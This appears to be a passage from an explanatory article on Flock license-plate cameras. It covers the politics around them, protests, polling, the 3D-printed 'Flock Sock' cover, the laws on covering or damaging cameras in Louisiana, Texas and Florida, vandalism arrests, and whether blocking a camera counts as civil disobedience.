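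The cameras became an issue in the November midterm campaigns. In Pennsylvania, both the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, and his Republican opponent supported a ban, according to the Associated Press story *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (Rankin, 2026). In Wisconsin, both candidates for governor promised limits. The Democrats there mocked the Republican candidate for saying in April that he didn't know what Flock cameras were.

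Some places have rejected plate readers altogether. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council in Albany, California, turned down a smaller network from Motorola just before its Flock contract expired. Englewood, Colorado, refused to replace Flock with Axon.

### The protest at TechCrunch Disrupt

When Langley spoke in San Francisco on October 14, dozens of people rallied outside with banners and anti-surveillance costumes. The organizers' statement, Fight for the Future's *San Franciscans Shun Flock GEO Garrett Langley Outside of TechCrunch Conference* (2026), lists local DeFlock chapters, the Silicon Valley Democratic Socialists and the Raging Grannies among the groups. Constantin reported that protesters said they had never consented to the cameras.

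The statement targeted Langley by name, as had some earlier criticism. After he apologized for calling privacy advocates terrorists, *Fighting back against the growing surveillance state* (2026), an August article in the activist outlet 48 Hills, questioned whether the apology was genuine. Langley had helped make himself a target by insulting his critics and defending the company in interviews. But a campaign against him could distract from local decisions, since a new chief executive would not change who can search a town's cameras.

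### Police chiefs and other supporters

Mitchell Davis III, the police chief of Hazel Crest, Illinois, and president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, called dropping the cameras "a huge mistake." He told Rankin that communities should instead have proper guidelines and hold officers accountable for misuse. Jeff Potts, who heads the Minnesota Chiefs of Police Association, said there was "no question" that plate readers can be very helpful.

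Flock said that cases would take longer to solve after Tempe's decision and that some victims might never get justice. That is plausible for some cases, especially car thefts, though nobody knows how many.

Davis's alternative is reasonable for a city that trusts its police department to check the searches, but it is harder to defend where the department failed to use the audit logs it already had.

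### What the polls show

In a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46 percent opposed the cameras in their communities and 38 percent supported them, a reversal from the year before, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. The National Policing Institute, a research organization, found a wider gap among 1,435 adults, with 54 percent opposed and 35 percent in favor.

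Many people who dislike the cameras still accept some uses of them. In NPI's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, 88 percent of respondents accepted using them to find missing or abducted children, but only 18 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. Support was strongest among people 65 and over, the only age group in which supporters outnumbered opponents. About 12 percent of respondents said that in the past year, worry about the cameras had affected which routes they took or whether they made a trip.

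A poll commissioned by LiveView Technologies, a surveillance company, was more favorable. KSL reported it under the headline *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*. That distinction doesn't clearly help Flock, because police can make a targeted search only after its cameras have recorded everyone who drove past.

Among people with an opinion in a CivicScience poll, 52 percent supported requiring case numbers for every search, and 43 percent supported canceling contracts over privacy concerns. Cutting data retention from 30 days to seven was no more popular than canceling. In NPI's survey, 58 percent said they would become more supportive if their police department adopted the safeguards they had chosen, but some of them already supported the cameras, and others might become less hostile to the cameras but still oppose them.

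Respondents most often chose an independent outside audit as the safeguard that would raise their confidence. Flock's August controls don't include one, and Tempe conducted its clean audits itself. NPI also tested accurate but one-sided messages about the cameras, which shifted policy preferences by less than five percentage points. Langley's plan to "better control our story" is therefore unlikely to win back many opponents.

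## What is the Flock Sock, and is it legal to use one?

The Flock Sock is a 3D-printed cover that slips over a Flock camera and blocks its view. Designing or owning one is probably legal. Putting one on a camera without permission is a crime in Louisiana and probably in Texas, even if it does no damage. The question is untested in Florida. There is little evidence that anyone has used one.

### Sun protection for cameras

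A user called SquidInk (spelled "Squidlink" in some reports) published the design on MakerWorld, a website where people share files for 3D printers. TechRadar covered the design and Flock's new controls in the same article on August 14, 2026, the day after Langley's apology.

SquidInk presented the cover as a way to "help protect these valuable civil servants from getting a bad sunburn." According to Jalopnik's *3D-Printed Flock Sock Covers Flock Cameras*, the listing also presented it as an alternative to ramming a camera with a car or cutting it with a chainsaw. Tom's Hardware's *3D-printing enthusiast creates ‘Flock Sock’ to blind controversial cameras, shares design* explains that people had been using paint and insulating foam, which can ruin a camera, and trash bags, which are dangerous to tie on at the cameras' height. A version with a carbon-fiber pattern costs $20.99.

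SquidInk called the cover "100% non-permanent" and claimed it comes off without damage. That may not always be true because, according to the listing, one common printing plastic can soften in the sun and mold itself to the camera. A loose cover could also fall onto the road.

News coverage doesn't seem to report any download figures, confirmed sightings of a Sock on a working camera, or arrests for using one. Neither MakerWorld nor Flock appears to have commented. A week after the Sock became news, Anderson listed paint, stickers, saws, cars and guns among the ways people had attacked Flock's cameras, but didn't mention printed covers. Some uses may have gone unreported, because a police employee who finds a Sock can simply remove it.

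### The man with the pool skimmer

Carl Gunn, a 77-year-old retiree in St. Petersburg, Florida, blocks cameras without touching them. On Saturdays in the summer of 2026, he sat beneath one in a camping chair and held up a pool skimmer with a sign on the end that read "DOWN WITH FLOCK CAMERAS." He told FOX 13 that other opponents were destroying property, adding, "I don't want to do that" (*St. Petersburg Flock cameras*). He also objected to Flock profiting from photographing people without their permission. "If they want to do it for profit, I want my paycheck," he said (Wilkins, 2026, *Wild Footage Shows Man Blocking Flock Camera With Comically Gigantic Protest Sign*).

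Two police cars came to one of his protests, and the caption on a widely shared video claimed that officers had arrested him. Wilkins found no case under his name in the county's court records. The St. Petersburg police later confirmed that his protest was legal, according to News 6's *DOWN WITH THE FLOCK* (2026).

Gunn inspired Brady O'Rourke's sign protests in Crystal, Minnesota, where the police have since removed all six cameras. FOX 9's *Crystal drops Flock cams after community concerns* reported that the police chief attributed the decision to residents' questions and concerns, including some from a community meeting. O'Rourke's sign may have helped raise those concerns, but it blocked the camera only while he stood there. One of Gunn's protests was scheduled to last three hours, less than 2 percent of the week.

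### Publishing a design and owning a cover

SquidInk probably committed no crime by publishing the design. In Reaves Legal's *Think before you touch that Flock camera*, the Texas defense attorney Walter Reaves writes that general advocacy against the cameras is protected speech, but the legal risk grows when people agree to commit a specific crime. A conspiracy charge in Texas requires an agreement to commit a felony. Posting a file for strangers to download involves no agreement with them, unlike planning with others to saw down cameras.

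Owning a Sock is probably legal too. The most relevant Louisiana and Texas laws punish people for what they do to a camera, not for having a cover at home. But if police found someone under a camera at midnight holding a Sock, they could treat it as evidence of an attempted crime.

### Blocking or damaging a camera

The law is much stricter about interfering with the camera itself, though it varies by state:

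| Act | Louisiana | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a sign in front of a camera | Possibly illegal | Untested | Legal, according to St. Petersburg police |
| Covering a camera without damage | Illegal | Probably a misdemeanor, possibly a felony | Untested |
| Painting or breaking a camera | Illegal | Misdemeanor or felony, depending mainly on the loss | Illegal, and police have made felony arrests |

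Louisiana has the clearest rules. The Louisiana Legislature's *Vandalizing, tampering with, or destroying a crime camera system* (2024) covers license-plate readers and makes it a crime to render one even temporarily inoperable. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. An older state law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Tampering with surveillance, accounting, inventory, or monitoring systems; definitions*, specifically forbids "obscuring" or "covering" any part of a surveillance system, which would matter if a defendant argued that a covered camera still works. Its maximum penalty is one year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Neither law requires damage, so the fact that the Sock comes off cleanly would not help a defendant. Read literally, the older law might also apply to a sign like Gunn's, although he would have a better free-speech argument than someone who used a Sock.

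Texas has no law specifically about plate readers. The Texas *Penal Code* classifies tampering with someone else's property as criminal mischief if it causes a financial loss or "substantial inconvenience." Inconvenience alone makes it a Class C misdemeanor, the lowest offense. A city may have to pay someone to drive out with a ladder and remove the cover, though SquidInk claimed that removal costs nothing. A loss of $100 would raise the offense to a Class B misdemeanor, and prosecutors can add together the losses from several cameras.

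Reaves also warns that blocking a camera could count as interrupting access to a computer system. He calls this a third-degree felony regardless of the amount of loss, and writes that the only arrest he had seen was for this offense. The charge seems hard to apply to a Sock, because the camera would stay online and keep sending pictures of the inside of the cover, but a defendant might have to pay a lawyer to argue that in court.

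In Florida, a Sock falls somewhere between Gunn's sign and the green paint that Christopher Iglesias allegedly sprayed over the lenses of six cameras. Iglesias faces charges of criminal mischief and damaging an electronic device, according to FOX 35's *Orlando man accused of spray-painting Flock cameras across 2 counties*. If a Sock came off without leaving a mark, prosecutors would find it harder to prove damage.

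The owner's consent also matters, so a city that puts trash bags over the cameras it leases is in a different legal position from a resident who does the same. Some cameras belong to homeowners associations or businesses. Covering one of these might not interfere with police property, but it would still require the owner's permission.

### Arrests, decoys and stakeouts

People have vandalized Flock cameras in at least 36 states, according to Anderson's review of local news reports. Moritz writes in *Is it Illegal to Interfere With Flock Cameras?* that most states have laws against damaging or interfering with crime-surveillance cameras. He mentions an Idaho man who faces a felony charge for driving his truck into one.

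The largest case against one person may be that of Jeffrey Sovern, an Air Force engineer. Police in Virginia accuse him of destroying or vandalizing 13 cameras over six months in 2025 (Williams, 2026, *Air Force Engineer Charged In Alleged Flock Camera Destruction Spree*). Sovern wrote on his fundraising page that his case could be "a catalyst in a bigger movement" (Gizmodo, *Flock cameras have a people love smashing them problem*).

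Charges vary considerably. A man in East Cobb, Georgia, faces an arson charge for allegedly burning cameras, according to WSB-TV's *Burning Flock cameras lands a local suspect behind bars* (2026). In Faribault, Minnesota, prosecutors charged a man with theft, property damage and interfering with emergency communications after he allegedly stole a camera and bragged about it, according to FOX 9's *Faribault man charged with stealing Flock camera*. He said the camera had been tracking him in and out of the city. Get The Coast's *Man arrested after Flock camera damaged in Destin* reported that deputies in Okaloosa County, Florida, arrested a man for felony criminal mischief even though the sheriff's office had deactivated all its Flock cameras.

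After thieves took several cameras in Oviedo, Florida, in July and August 2026, a police officer made decoys with his own 3D printer, and colleagues watched them overnight. They arrested Evan Meyer on August 20 after he allegedly cut one down and smashed it. He told them he had heard online about misuse of the cameras. The decoy was worth a few dollars at most, but he faces three felony charges, partly because he believed it was real, according to 404 Media's *Man Charged With 3 Felonies For Breaking 3D-Printed ‘Decoy’ Flock Camera*.

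The Oviedo police said a real camera costs $800 plus installation. At that price, destroying one in Texas would be a Class A misdemeanor, and destroying four as part of one scheme would be a felony.

Someone using a Sock could face the same kind of stakeout. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reports that government bulletins warned police about online talk of destroying cameras and advised them to patrol more around plate readers.

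It is unclear whether vandalism persuades cities to give up their cameras. In Duluth, Minnesota, thieves and vandals stole or damaged six of nine cameras after June, and the police are not renewing the contract. Police in Winona, also in Minnesota, don't plan to reinstall their stolen cameras, according to Sahan Journal. But many cities dropped Flock that summer because residents complained, so Duluth might have done so anyway. WUSF's *Flock camera debate moves from protests to vandalism* (2026) reported that police in St. Petersburg planned just to remove the paint after someone painted a camera gold, the third such incident there in five months.

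### Is a harmless cover civil disobedience?

The best argument for the Sock is that, if it works as SquidInk claims, it lets people protest without hurting anyone or damaging public property. The cameras photograph every driver without consent, and drivers who object can avoid them only by taking another route.

But civil disobedience usually means breaking a law openly and accepting the punishment. SquidInk advertised the Sock as quick to put on and as a way to avoid "some of the troublesome labels that Uncle Sam might stick to you." A person who covers a camera at night and drives home isn't accepting punishment. Gunn protests openly, but he isn't breaking the law if the St. Petersburg police are right. Someone who put a Sock on a camera in daylight and waited for the police would be a better example of civil disobedience, and might also get a court to rule on whether using one is legal.

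One objection is that blocking a camera can obstruct an investigation. A defender of the cameras quoted in *Minn. Cities Hit by Wave of Flock Camera Thefts and Vandalism* warned that when one goes offline, "an investigative lead can disappear" and officers may miss an alert about an abducted child. Blocking any one camera carries a small but real risk. A camera in Hewitt, Texas, helped police protect a domestic violence victim, and someone who covered it could not have known that she depended on it.

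Another objection is that one person shouldn't override an elected council. Oviedo's mayor, Megan Sladek, wrote that "vandalism is wrong" whatever the target, and pointed out that days before Meyer's arrest, a majority of the council had agreed to consider ending the city's use of Flock. Meyer could have asked the council to remove the camera instead of risking a felony conviction.

This objection is weaker in towns where the police leased the cameras without a public vote, and weaker still when a business installed the camera. But a resident who covers a camera hasn't consulted the neighbors either, and many people who dislike the cameras still accept their use in finding missing children. Hundreds of local governments have dropped their plate readers, so it is also hard to argue that legal methods don't work.

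### One camera out of 120,000

Covering one camera for a day would prevent about 5,500 of the network's more than 650 million daily scans. To reduce the total by 1 percent, people would have to keep about 1,200 average cameras covered at once. The St. Petersburg police said they don't check their cameras every day, but a camera that suddenly stops reading plates should be easy for Flock to notice.

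Covering one camera can have a larger effect on a small local network. In Crystal, which had six cameras, it would have blocked a sixth of the city's network, but a commuter near Atlanta who passes 22 cameras on the way home would still pass 21 working ones. Breaking cameras also leaves others working. After someone broke two Flock cameras at a park in Cobb County, Georgia, other cameras led police to a 20-year-old suspect, according to WSB-TV's *20-year-old accused of damaging 2 Flock cameras at metro Atlanta park* (2026).

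Figures from Raleigh, North Carolina, give a rough idea of what police would lose if someone covered a camera. The city's budget pays for about 25 cameras at Flock's usual price. The city says Flock helped in 244 cleared cases, which is roughly one per camera every two months. If each case depended on a single camera, covering one for a week would have about a one-in-eight chance of affecting a case, and police might solve that case anyway. Plate readers recorded the Brown University gunman's car 14 times, so losing one sighting would probably have made little difference.

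For the same reason, a Sock would do little to protect a woman whose former husband is a police officer and is tracking her car. If four cameras each photograph her car once a day and someone covers one, he can still see where she was three times a day, or more than 1,000 times a year.
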